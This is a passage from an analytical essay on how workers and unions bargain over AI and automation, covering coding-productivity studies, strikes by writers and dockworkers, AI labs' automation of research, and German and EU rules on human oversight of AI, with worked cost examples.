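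The AI tools did not require this, since the company could have set a minimum level of human review and accepted a slower increase in output. It chose to count completed pull requests but not to measure how carefully people read them. He et al. describe an order from top management and mention no negotiation, whereas the data shop steward at Kongsberg would have seen such a system before the company installed it.

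The company's spending on its main coding tool reached $856 a month per developer by April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. That is far less than a programmer's salary, so cost alone would not have stopped a competitor from doing the same. But He and colleagues don't report whether the extra code brought in customers or revenue. They also think the company was an unusually favourable case, because it was enthusiastic about AI and had many new programs. The study shows that managers can double a measure of activity, but it doesn't show whether a rival that had not doubled it would have lost business.

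### Writing code and releasing software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) come closer to an answer by tracking work through to finished products. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier.

AI coding tools can be divided into three generations. The first completes lines of code as the developer types, the second writes and edits code with the developer, and the third carries out tasks on its own. Developers who had adopted all three made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases (finished versions of a program).

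Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the human work that still has to follow the writing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights, shows how strong the effect is:

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here *X* is the amount of code, *H* is the human effort spent on reviewing and finishing it, and *Y* is the finished output. All three start at 1. If AI raises *X* to 2.8 and *H* stays at 1, *Y* rises to only 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise *Y* only to 1.26. If *X* is 2.8 and *H* rises to 1.5, *Y* reaches 1.80.

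Customers benefited even less than one would expect from the number of releases. Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in four online stores, including Apple's and Google's, and found that the number was rising in most of them. But total use of new applications in the three months after release had not increased in any store, and a growing share of these applications failed to find even a modest audience.

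The competitive pressure to adopt AI could still be real despite these results. A developer who publishes 30 per cent more releases in the same working time spends about 23 per cent less time on each. In the earlier example of the metal parts, a cost difference of 8 per cent was enough for method B to displace method A. Rivalry can also be fierce when total use is flat, since one firm can take another's customers without changing the total. And the study covers hardly any of the software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses, where much of the money is.

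The gap does show that measures of activity greatly exaggerate how much a firm loses by waiting. A board may panic on hearing that rivals are writing nearly three times as much code, even though those rivals are releasing perhaps a third more software, of uncertain value. Activity has continued to grow since then. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts 16.46 million public commits credited to AI tools in September 2026, almost twenty times as many as a year earlier, but cautions that such figures don't establish how much usable software resulted.

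The people who review and finish the work also gain some leverage from the gap, as machinists did when the cutting programs they worked beside were unreliable. If reviewers refused to approve code they had not read, releases would slow down however fast the AI wrote it. But this bottleneck also gives the employer a reason to automate reviewing, and the company that He and colleagues studied did so within months.

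### The Hollywood writers

Film and television writers bargained over AI before the studios had come to depend on it. About 11,500 members of the Writers Guild of America went on strike in May 2023. They wanted the studios to agree that AI would not write or rewrite scripts, that writers would not have to work from AI-generated material, and that nobody would train AI on their work. The studios had responded by offering annual meetings to discuss technology.

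The writers had leverage because production soon runs out of scripts without them, and from July the actors' union was on strike too. But the studios had a reserve of finished programmes and held out for 148 days. AI was only one issue, alongside pay, residuals and the number of writers on each show, so nobody can say how long the writers would have struck for the AI terms alone.

The contract they won allows AI, but its main effect was to remove much of the saving from using it in place of a writer. Studios often pay less for rewriting an existing script than for a new one, so a studio might have generated a draft with AI and hired a writer to improve it at the lower rate. Under the contract, AI-generated text does not count as literary or source material, and a writer who starts from it keeps the pay and credit due for original work. A studio must tell writers if any material it gives them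 came from AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require them to.

This resembles the union rate of 40 for machinists, which removed the advantage of method B without forbidding anyone to buy the equipment. The agreement also covered the major studios together, so none could gain an advantage over the others by refusing. The writers therefore steered the technology in a limited sense, since they gained some say over whether to use AI systems but had no influence on which ones companies developed.

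The writers were much less successful over AI training. The contract only preserved the guild's right to argue that training AI on its members' scripts was unlawful or a breach of their rights. Studios usually own the copyright in scripts, so the guild depended on them to sue. In December 2024 it wrote to the studios, complaining that they had done nothing to stop AI companies from using its members' work. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, but to protect their own characters.

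The contract also could not make studios commission more work, and its rules on AI did little for writers without jobs. The number of television writing jobs fell by 42 per cent in the 2023–24 season, according to the guild. AI is an unlikely cause, because the strike took up part of that season and the studios were already cutting back after years of heavy spending on streaming. The contract ran only until 1 May 2026, so the guild had to defend its terms again after three years, with fewer of its members working.

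### The East Coast docks

The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents American dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts but not the Pacific, has taken a harder line than Harry Bridges did in 1960. In 2024 it demanded a complete ban on automation, including machines that still need some human control. Its 2018 contract had already excluded fully automated terminals and required agreement on staffing before employers could bring in partly automated equipment.

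The union's dispute with employers began over enforcement of their contract. In June 2024 the union broke off national talks, saying that a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was breaching the contract by using an automatic gate to process lorries without union members. About 45,000 dockworkers went on strike on 1 October. They returned to work after three days, when employers offered a pay rise of about 62 per cent over six years and the two sides postponed negotiations over automation.

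The dockworkers had more leverage than almost any other group of workers. Most cargo bound for the eastern United States has no other practical way in, and a long strike a few weeks before a presidential election would have embarrassed the government. President Biden declined to use his legal power to suspend the strike. In December, President-elect Donald Trump publicly sided with the union, arguing that automation saved far too little money to justify the harm to workers.

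The union did not get its complete ban. But the six-year contract that members approved in February 2025, which runs until September 2030, still prohibits full automation, so employers cannot run terminals without workers. It allows partly automated equipment on conditions that protect existing jobs and tie new technology to additional ones. The dockworkers have therefore limited automation for the length of the contract and kept some control over the form it takes.

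If automated ports are cheaper to run, American importers will pay for the limits on automation. But a port in Rotterdam can't unload a container bound for New Jersey, so port employers lose much less to competition than a manufacturer would. The dispute over the gate at Mobile shows that the union has to find breaches itself. It had enough power to make this one a national issue, but a small union with the same contract language might have had to accept the breach.

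### An arbitration at Politico

Journalists can't stop much of the economy by striking, and their agreements on AI rely more on contract procedures. In 2024 the union at Politico, an American political news company, won a contract that required sixty days' notice of any AI that would significantly affect members' duties. It also required human oversight and compliance with the company's ethical standards when Politico used AI to gather news.

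Politico published AI-written live summaries during the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate in 2024, and in 2025 introduced an AI tool that wrote reports for subscribers. The union complained that Politico had done so without notice or proper human oversight. An arbitrator agreed in late 2025 that the company had breached the contract. He accepted that AI was much faster, but held that its output in these cases did not match human work for accuracy and accountability.

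This ruling is the clearest evidence that workers can enforce an AI clause against an employer who prefers to ignore it. It is also useful to other newsrooms, many of which have similar terms, although it does not bind other arbitrators. But it came more than a year after the first summaries appeared. A company in a hurry might accept occasional losses in arbitration unless the remedy is expensive or the contract lets the union stop a system while the dispute continues.

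Notice and oversight also don't protect jobs. Business Insider, whose journalists have a union, cut about a fifth of its staff in May 2025 and said in the same announcement that it would use AI more. Its managers blamed the company's reliance on traffic from search engines and other sources it didn't control, so the cuts were not simply a case of AI replacing journalists.

### Hyundai's humanoid robots

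In January 2026 Hyundai, which controls the American robot maker Boston Dynamics, presented a version of the humanoid robot Atlas for use in its factories. It planned to start with sorting parts in 2028 and move on to assembly by about 2030. Later that month Hyundai's union in South Korea announced that not a single robot would enter its members' workplaces unless the union and managers agreed. President Lee Jae-myung responded that people could not avoid such a change and would have to adapt to it.

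The union represents around 40,000 workers and can halt Hyundai's main factories, as it showed with partial strikes in September 2025. It also has an advantage in timing, because Hyundai's workers knew the company's plans two years ahead. The machinists Noble studied had no one to speak for them when the Air Force wrote its specifications.

Hyundai, however, planned to use the first robots at its new plant in the US state of Georgia, where the Korean union has no members. If Atlas works well there, the company could expand production in Georgia and let its Korean factories shrink without bringing robots into them. Hyundai would then be like the employer who can pay 25 for the downgraded job abroad. The union could bargain over where Hyundai makes its cars as well as how, but Korean workers would then be asking for work that Americans also want.

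### The workers nobody hears about

All four disputes involve workers who already had a union and, in three of the cases, could stop a valuable business from operating. Only about 6 per cent of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union. Reporters also pay more attention to film writers and journalists than to clerks or translators, and more to strikes than to firms that quietly stop replacing staff. These cases show that workers can change how employers use AI, but not how often they succeed. The success rate across all workplaces is probably much lower. Protests by staff inside AI companies are even less typical, since few other employees are so hard to replace.

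Employers also use technology to prevent unions from forming. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined union campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University using 142 documents, including press reports, organisers' accounts and legal filings. The four tactics in the title appeared at all three employers, which used technology to watch workers, keep them apart, broadcast anti-union messages and get work done without strikers. Surveillance was the most common tactic, with 33 examples.

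These tactics interfere with the earliest stage of organising, when, as Reiber and colleagues describe, organisers map the relationships in a workplace through many private conversations. Software that schedules shifts or records messages for ordinary business reasons can also make these conversations rarer or riskier. The employer does not have to buy anything new, which is one reason a union that wants to bargain over AI may need to ask about systems that nobody calls AI.

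The study can't show how common these tactics are, because the researchers chose campaigns in which reporters had already described a large role for technology. They did not seek the employers' accounts. Several of the researchers have been labour activists, and the first author took part in the Boston University campaign.

That campaign included an early attempt to use AI against a strike. When graduate workers at the university stopped teaching in March 2024, a dean suggested that professors could use generative AI to give students feedback or help run discussions. After an outcry, the university said it did not believe AI could replace its teaching assistants. The strike lasted nearly seven months and ended with a contract, so the graduate workers' labour was evidently still worth paying for, though AI has since become much better at giving feedback on essays.

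## Whether workers keep leverage when AI can replace them

Nearly all the workers who changed how employers used a technology, such as machinists and dockers, could do serious damage by stopping work. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose this kind of power once employers can use AI in place of workers. If so, machine tools are a poor guide to what will happen with AI, because N/C machines still needed someone beside them, whereas a good enough AI system could do the work of the people who refuse to work with it.

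An AI system could weaken a strike long before it was as good as the strikers.

### What a strike costs the employer

Suppose a firm earns 100 a day after paying for materials. It pays 60 in wages and keeps 40. If everyone strikes and production stops, the firm loses 40 a day and the workers lose 60. Now suppose AI can maintain a share *a* of normal output during the strike. The firm earns 100*a* and pays no wages, so each day of the strike costs it 40 − 100*a*.

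| Share of output AI keeps up | Firm keeps each day | Cost of the strike to the firm | Firm's loss for each 1 the workers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 20 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 60 | −20 | None: the firm gains |

If AI can produce 40% of what the workforce did, the strike costs the firm nothing. Rent and interest don't affect this result, because the firm pays them whether or not workers strike.

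If AI could sustain 40 per cent of output for years, the firm would do equally well by dismissing everyone. The calculation therefore matters most where AI can cover for workers for a few weeks but not permanently, perhaps because managers check its work and put off difficult cases. Workers could not win a short strike in that situation, even though the firm would want them back in the long run.

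The danger point also depends on pay. If the union raises the wage bill from 60 to 70, the firm keeps only 30 in normal times, so the next strike won't hurt it if AI can maintain 30 per cent of output. With a wage bill of 40, AI would have to maintain 60 per cent. This is another reason for workers to use some of their leverage to gain a say over what the firm installs, rather than using it all to raise pay.

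The example leaves out several things. If AI costs 20 to run for every 100 of output, the danger point rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Customers who receive less than half their orders may leave for good, which could keep a strike effective well beyond 0.5. A strike fund that pays workers 30 a day halves their loss and lets them hold out longer, but it doesn't increase the firm's daily loss. A firm that can sell from stock, or catch up on orders afterwards, loses less than the formula implies.

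### When the remaining work is essential

The formula also assumes that output falls in proportion to the work left undone, which is often wrong. Suppose every order requires ten tasks, and AI does nine but a person has to do the tenth. If that person stops, the firm can't complete any orders, so *a* is zero even though AI does nine-tenths of the work.

Suppose this firm has dismissed nine-tenths of its workers. Its daily wage bill is now 6 and it spends 14 on AI. Competition has reduced its daily earnings from 100 to 60, so it keeps 40. If the remaining workers strike and the firm switches off the AI, the firm loses 40 a day and the workers lose 6. The firm therefore loses 6.67 for each 1 the workers lose, ten times as much as before automation. The dismissed workers have no leverage. Software development may be closer to this case than to the first one, since Demirer and colleagues estimated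 that AI-written code is a poor substitute for the human work that follows it.

Whether any essential tasks will remain for workers is uncertain. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, describes two scenarios from the economists Korinek and Suh. In one, there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, so AI keeps taking over tasks but never all of them. In the other, the brain's finite computing power limits how complex human work can be, and AI eventually does all of it. Past inventions have kept creating new jobs, which seems to favour the first scenario. But Nottingham quotes a reply by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who argue that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. For example, someone who writes prompts for an AI system decides what she wants, reads the result and judges whether to try again. A machine with those abilities could do the new job as soon as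 it appeared.

Nottingham had hoped people could stay ahead by using AI to take on harder tasks, but came to accept that significant wages give employers an incentive to automate whatever people still do. In the firm with ten tasks, the incentive is much larger than the wage bill of 6, because automating the last task would also remove the threat of losing 40 a day. Presidente's finding that firms use more robots where stoppages are expensive suggests that employers respond to such threats. Essential workers may be very powerful for a while, but their employers have the strongest reasons to replace them.

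### How far AI companies still need their staff

AI companies are likely to be among the first to manage without workers, since they have the best models and employees who know how to use them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, found in October that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's AI research and development as a whole. AI had automated some of the work, but humans remained involved. According to the news site Decrypt, about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

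This is good evidence that Google still depends on people, but it doesn't mean that *a* is 0.12. One person might steer AI through changes that ten people used to write, and a few managers might do this during a strike. Google's income wouldn't fall by 88 per cent either, because its search engine and advertising would keep running on existing software. In the short run, a programmers' strike would mainly delay new products, including the next model, which could still be very expensive for a company in a close race.

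OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, choose which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that in November, OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed three-quarters of complex coding tasks in inference (running a trained model). With results this uneven, OpenAI would struggle to replace its researchers all at once, because one task that AI can't do may delay the rest.

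Other evidence suggests faster change. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the analysis.

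In November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps scientists build its successors, a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His assessment also sounded more favorable than the one in his company's October report.

AI can add to a researcher's leverage as long as it can't work without her. If it doubles what she achieves, each day she strikes delays twice as much research. Once AI can do the last essential part of her job, she can lose that leverage quickly. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, two and a half years before the East Coast dockers' contract expires. The company may miss that target, but by its own measurements it reached the previous one on time.

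### What staff at AI companies have done with their leverage

For now, researchers and engineers at AI companies probably have more leverage than most workers. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. But Steinhoff (2019), in *Critiquing the New Autonomy of Immaterial Labour*, notes that Google still intended to work with the military in other areas. He considered labour's victories over AI companies until then "decidedly local, temporary or marginal".

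Later events mostly support him. Other contractors, including Palantir, continued the work on Maven. In April 2024 Google fired about fifty employees after sit-ins against its cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 Google dropped the promise it had made after the Maven protests not to develop AI for weapons. That spring, about 300 of Google DeepMind's staff in London were trying to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because of the company's military ties.

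Staff at OpenAI won much faster in November 2023. After the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. The company could not have replaced nearly all its staff, and they had somewhere else to go. But they used their leverage to bring back an executive, not to restrain the technology, and many of them owned shares that would gain value if the company grew. Highly paid staff may be able to slow AI down but have very little wish to do so.

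Steinhoff also considers the low-paid workers who label data and correct mistakes. AI companies need this work until they can automate it. He thinks these workers have some leverage too, but it would be hard for them to use because their jobs are insecure and companies can easily replace them.

### Ports, chips and power

AI companies also depend on other workers to make and ship chips, and to build, cool and power data centres. Steinhoff cites dockers as a small group that can shut down much of an economy. If AI becomes as basic to business as transport, he expects skilled AI workers to have similar leverage, at least until companies automate the production of AI itself.

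Workers at a bottleneck can have less leverage than they appear to. In August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike, and there was no obvious way to run flights without them. President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000. Supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had stayed at work kept at least half the flights running, which was enough to defeat the strike. The controllers seem to have expected *a* to be close to zero, but it was higher, even without AI. Samsung, one of the largest makers of memory chips, faced a strike by several thousand workers in July 2024. It reported no disruption to production, since chip factories are already highly automated.

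Data centres need many electricians and builders during construction but few workers afterwards. Construction workers could delay the growth of AI, but they would have much less power over systems already running, and a company could build its next data centre somewhere else. Governments also often restrict strikes in the power industry, which data centres depend on. Workers who could still disrupt AI would have to strike on behalf of people in other occupations, such as clerks and translators, and dockers, for example, have mainly used their power to protect dockers.

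### Autonomy or obsolescence

Some of operaismo's heirs were much more hopeful about skilled technical workers. Post-operaismo, a later current that includes Antonio Negri, Michael Hardt and Paolo Virno, emphasises "immaterial labour", which produces information, communication and relationships. As Steinhoff reconstructs the argument, workers absorb new technology into their own skills and habits, and computer networks then let them cooperate without a manager. On this view, employers can no longer direct production and can only take a share of what people produce together.

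The argument relies on the belief that machines can't acquire some human abilities, such as certain kinds of creativity and communication. If that belief is right, some essential tasks would always need people, and workers would keep their leverage however much else AI could do.

Steinhoff tested post-operaismo on the AI industry, where the theory should hold if it holds anywhere. He interviewed workers and managers and found that managers supervised work in familiar ways, organising it into short cycles with a method called Scrum and tracking it with software. Researchers depended on computing power owned by a few large companies. Those companies were also starting to automate their own data scientists' work with AutoML, software that builds machine-learning models with less human help. Steinhoff concludes that post-operaismo "mistakes obsolescence for autonomy".

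His evidence about daily work is thin because he interviewed few people, none of them women or low-paid workers who label data. The AutoML of 2019 was also very limited by today's standards. But he was right about the direction of change, since AI agents now do far more of the industry's research than AutoML could.

He also noticed that machine learning can automate a task without anyone first working out how people do it. This weakens one source of leverage that Pasquinelli's theory suggested. Insurance clerks could bargain by withholding a detailed record of how they decide claims only if their employer needed that record. An employer whose AI system learned to assess claims from other data would not need it.

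In a 2019 book, Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and Steinhoff take the argument further and consider whether capital could become independent of human beings altogether, as well as of their labour. Steinhoff traces part of the idea to the economist David Ricardo, who reasoned that if machinery did all the work, only those who owned or could hire the machines would be entitled to consume anything. These Marxists fear much the same outcome as Kulveit and colleagues, and they too warn that resistance may lead to more automation. Steinhoff denies that the outcome is fixed, but he offers workers little beyond the tentative suggestion that companies may become vulnerable to sabotage as they rely on systems they don't understand. Sabotage might do a lot of damage, but it would not give workers a say in how employers use AI.

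### Turning leverage into law

Workers could instead use their leverage now to secure protection that would outlast it. However, in a simplified simulation by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during early automation and collapse before AI has taken over every task. If actual wages follow this path, workers will have the least reason to complain shortly before they lose the power to act. The West Coast dockers let their pay guarantee lapse at such a moment.

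Laws generally last longer than contracts, and they cover every firm in the country, including workers without a union. Korinek and Suh modelled a society that reserves some jobs for people, such as priest and judge, even when AI could do them. Nottingham reports that enough of these jobs could keep labour scarce and wages rising, though society would give up a growing share of its potential output. Nottingham dislikes the idea because it sacrifices growth to protect people who already have the jobs.

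Such a law would keep *a* close to zero and, unlike an income from the state, would give the workers it protected the means to defend it. If an insurer could not legally settle a claim without a person's decision, a strike by the people who made those decisions would stop settlements however capable the AI was. But the state would still have to enforce the law against employers who could save a lot of money by breaking it.

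David Duvenaud doubts that states will keep protecting people they don't need. In his interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he compared people in an AI economy to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land and had political connections, but most of the new wealth went to others. But their decline was slow and comfortable, and most workers would gladly accept a similar one.

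Pensioners are a more encouraging example. They can't strike, but democratic governments pay them large sums, partly because they vote. Duvenaud could reply that pensioners live in countries that still need other people's work and taxes. No country has yet been able to do without its people's labour, so nobody knows whether votes would protect a whole population in that situation.

### Rival states

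Duvenaud also expects competition between states to override what people vote for. He says politicians will promise to keep humans in charge, but whichever party wins will find that it can't keep the promise. He thinks unrest could make this worse. If 30 or 40 per cent of people had no job and plenty of time to protest, a government that let them might be at a disadvantage against governments that restricted civil liberties. By the same reasoning, a country whose unions could halt AI projects would worry about rivals without such unions.

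But rivalry can also strengthen workers, because a stoppage can make a government fall behind its rivals. In 1940 Britain banned most strikes, but it also made Ernest Bevin, the leader of its largest union, minister of labour. When miners at Betteshanger in Kent struck anyway in 1942, the authorities fined about a thousand of them and jailed three union officials. The government soon released the officials, and hardly any of the men paid their fines, because the country needed coal. The miners would have had little to bargain with if machines could have dug the coal without them.

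The pressure is also stronger in some areas than in others. A government that feared a rival's weapons could exempt military AI from its labour laws and still let insurance clerks overrule a computer. Protecting the clerks would then mainly slow economic growth. If one country grows by 2 per cent a year and an equally rich rival by 3 per cent, the rival's economy will be about 22 per cent larger after twenty years, which many countries could accept. If AI let the rival grow by 12 per cent a year, its economy would be about six and a half times as large. A country that far behind would probably have to give up its protections unless its rivals had agreed to similar ones.

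## What the argument implies for human oversight of AI

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight of AI to fall behind firms that cede more control to it, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive". They also doubt that close oversight would work, because AI may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow.

Human oversight of AI can fail because people can't follow what a system does, or because the firm doesn't want to pay people who could. In the first case, a right to overrule the system won't help them much. The second case arises often, and the amount of oversight then depends partly on who pays for it, who may stop the system and whether rivals have to follow the same rule. A Marxian would call oversight a relation of production, like the authority to edit a program at Kongsberg.

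On this reading, employers may resist oversight even when it is cheap, because they know that a veto over an AI system gives workers leverage. Someone who can stop the system because it is dangerous can also stop it during a dispute over pay, much as the operators at TRW used their override dials for more than saving parts.

### Contract clauses and works councils

A union can write human review into its contract, as the journalists at Politico did. The union learns of a new system from any notice the contract requires, or from members who come across it. If the employer breaks the clause, the union files a grievance, which goes to an arbitrator if the two sides can't settle it.

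American employers can usually go on using a disputed system until the arbitrator rules, unless the contract makes them switch it off first.

German law often makes employers wait before introducing new technology. Employees in private workplaces with at least five permanent staff may elect a works council, which is separate from the union. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technical equipment designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any equipment capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer's purpose, so it covers much workplace software. The employer must also tell the council about planned AI in good time and pay for an expert to help assess it.

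If the council and the employer can't agree, either can go to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers from each side and an impartial chair. The board's decision binds both. If the employer goes ahead alone, the council can ask a labour court to order it to stop. The council can therefore make the employer wait for the board's decision, but it can't block a system forever.

This right is limited because it depends on monitoring. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court allowed an employer to let staff use ChatGPT through private accounts without the works council's agreement, because the employer couldn't see what they did there. And an AI system that replaces a whole department may leave no employees for it to monitor. In a firm with more than twenty employees, the council could then demand compensation for the people who lost their jobs, but it could not use section 87 to block the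 system. Workers therefore have less say over AI that replaces them, the kind that worries Kulveit and colleagues, than over AI they work with. Fewer than half of Germany's private-sector employees have a works council.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act also covers workplaces without a union or works council, though its oversight rules apply only to uses it classes as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Some of these rules bind the system's supplier. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the supplier must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and halt it with a stop button or similar means.

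The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority". If the organisation has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. Neither article requires a person to check every decision, though two people must usually confirm an identification that a system makes from faces or other bodily features.

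Article 26(7) also obliges an employer to tell affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system on them, but it doesn't entitle them to see test results or to refuse the system's use. *Recital 92* on artificialintelligenceact.eu makes clear that they keep any consultation rights they have under other laws. Authorities can fine an employer that ignores its Article 26 duties up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Workers can complain to an authority, but the employer may keep the system running during the investigation.

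None of these high-risk rules applies yet, because the EU amended the Act in July 2026 to delay them, a few days before most of them were due to start. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were not ready. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows no changes to the wording of Article 26, so employers have the same duties but more time to comply.

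The Platform Work Directive gives stronger rights to people who find work through apps. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) put the number of these workers in the EU at about 43 million and describe how companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to assign work, set pay and dismiss workers. According to EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, the directive requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee these automated decisions and to give them the right to override the decisions. The directive also protects these overseers from dismissal for using that right. Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker.

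A courier can ask the platform to explain and review a decision, and the platform has two weeks to reply. At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate how its automated decisions have affected workers. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that this goes further than the AI Act. Workers' representatives receive the evaluation results, so they don't have to rely on what individual couriers notice. The same rules apply to all platforms operating in the EU, and a meal delivery platform can't avoid them by moving abroad because it has to deliver the meals locally.

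But the directive takes effect through national laws, and governments had until 2 December 2026 to pass them. According to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, though several other countries already had some of the rules. Where a government hasn't passed the laws, a courier generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. The European Commission can take a late government to court, but by the time it wins, the platform may have replaced its algorithm several times.

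### Staff who report dangers

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has explicitly protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The protection covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, according to a guide by Koivula and Koch. They may report to the employer or directly to a public authority. If the employer then dismisses or demotes them, it has to prove that the report was not the reason. A successful claimant can get the job back with full back pay.

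Someone who reports a breach is entitled to a reply, normally within three months, but not to any new information about the system. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces part of the Act, also accepts reports. It aims to say within fourteen working days whether a case falls within its powers, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. If the employer does nothing, the whistleblower may be legally protected if they go to the press.

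These rules protect people who warn others about a system, but they don't let anyone stop it. They also cover only reports of suspected breaches of the law, and a dangerous practice may be legal. Until December 2027, for example, a bank that gives its reviewers no real authority won't be breaking Article 26. To be protected, a clerk who reported this would have to show that it might breach some other law, such as data protection law.

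### A bank that wants to stop reviewing loans

Suppose a German bank wants an AI system to decide 400 loan applications a day without review. The staff object, and the bank offers to keep one reviewer. She works eight hours a day, so she has 72 seconds for each application. The bank judges her by how many she clears, and she must write a justification whenever she disagrees with the system. Her manager can overrule her, and only he can switch the system off.

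The staff propose a team of reviewers instead, with ten minutes for each application, training in how the system tends to fail, and the right to refuse a decision or suspend the system. Assume that the system wrongly refuses 20 creditworthy people a day, and that each mistake costs the applicant 500 and the bank 50 in lost profit. A reviewer costs 240 a day. If the single reviewer catches a tenth of the mistakes and the team catches four-fifths, the daily figures are:

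| | One reviewer, 72 seconds each | Team, ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of review | 240 | 2,000 |
| Wrong refusals caught | 2 | 16 |
| Loss avoided by applicants | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Loss avoided by the bank | 100 | 800 |

The team costs the bank 1,760 more than the single reviewer but saves it only 700 more, so the bank is 1,060 a day worse off. Applicants are 7,000 better off. A bank that hired the team voluntarily would be at a disadvantage of 2.65 per application, much as Kulveit and colleagues predict.

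But the disadvantage exists because applicants bear most of the cost of the mistakes. If the bank had to compensate them for half their losses, the team would save the bank another 3,500 a day. The bank would then hire the team voluntarily, provided that applicants could find out they had been wrongly refused. A rule requiring every lender to review applications properly would also remove the disadvantage.

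The AI Act may not be that rule, even once it applies. The bank could say that its single reviewer has been trained and has an override button. Article 26 requires "necessary support" for her but sets no minimum review time and leaves the bank free to organise its own resources. A court might decide that 72 seconds isn't real oversight, but no court has had to yet. The Platform Work Directive is better on this point because it expressly requires enough staff. The EU's data-protection law already restricts important decisions that a computer makes alone, and a reviewer who can't change the outcome may not count as human involvement.

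The works council could probably get more. The law firm DLA Piper advises companies to record and analyse overrides, so that patterns of disagreement can help improve the system. That is sensible, but the bank could also use the record to see which reviewers slow it down. Because recording overrides makes the system capable of monitoring employees, section 87 applies. The council could agree to the recording on condition that managers don't use it to judge individuals. It might also get a minimum time for each application as part of the deal, although section 87 doesn't strictly entitle it to one.

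The right to suspend the system matters most when the system repeats a mistake. Suppose an update causes it to refuse everyone who has recently changed jobs. The single reviewer can object to the cases she notices, but the other refusals take effect. A member of the team could halt all decisions about such applicants until somebody found the fault.

### Losing the skill to supervise

Suppose the system improves and wrongly refuses only 2 people a day instead of 20. If the single reviewer and the team still catch the same shares, the team prevents 1.4 more mistakes a day than the single reviewer. This saves applicants and the bank a combined 770 but costs an extra 1,760, so careful review of every application is no longer worth the money, even counting all the harm to applicants.

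One person might still be able to check a sample, spending ten minutes on each of 40 randomly chosen applications a day. If an update affected 2 per cent of applicants, the first day's sample would have a 55 per cent chance of including at least one of them, rising to 98 per cent within five days. But the reviewer would have to recognise the mistake when she saw it.

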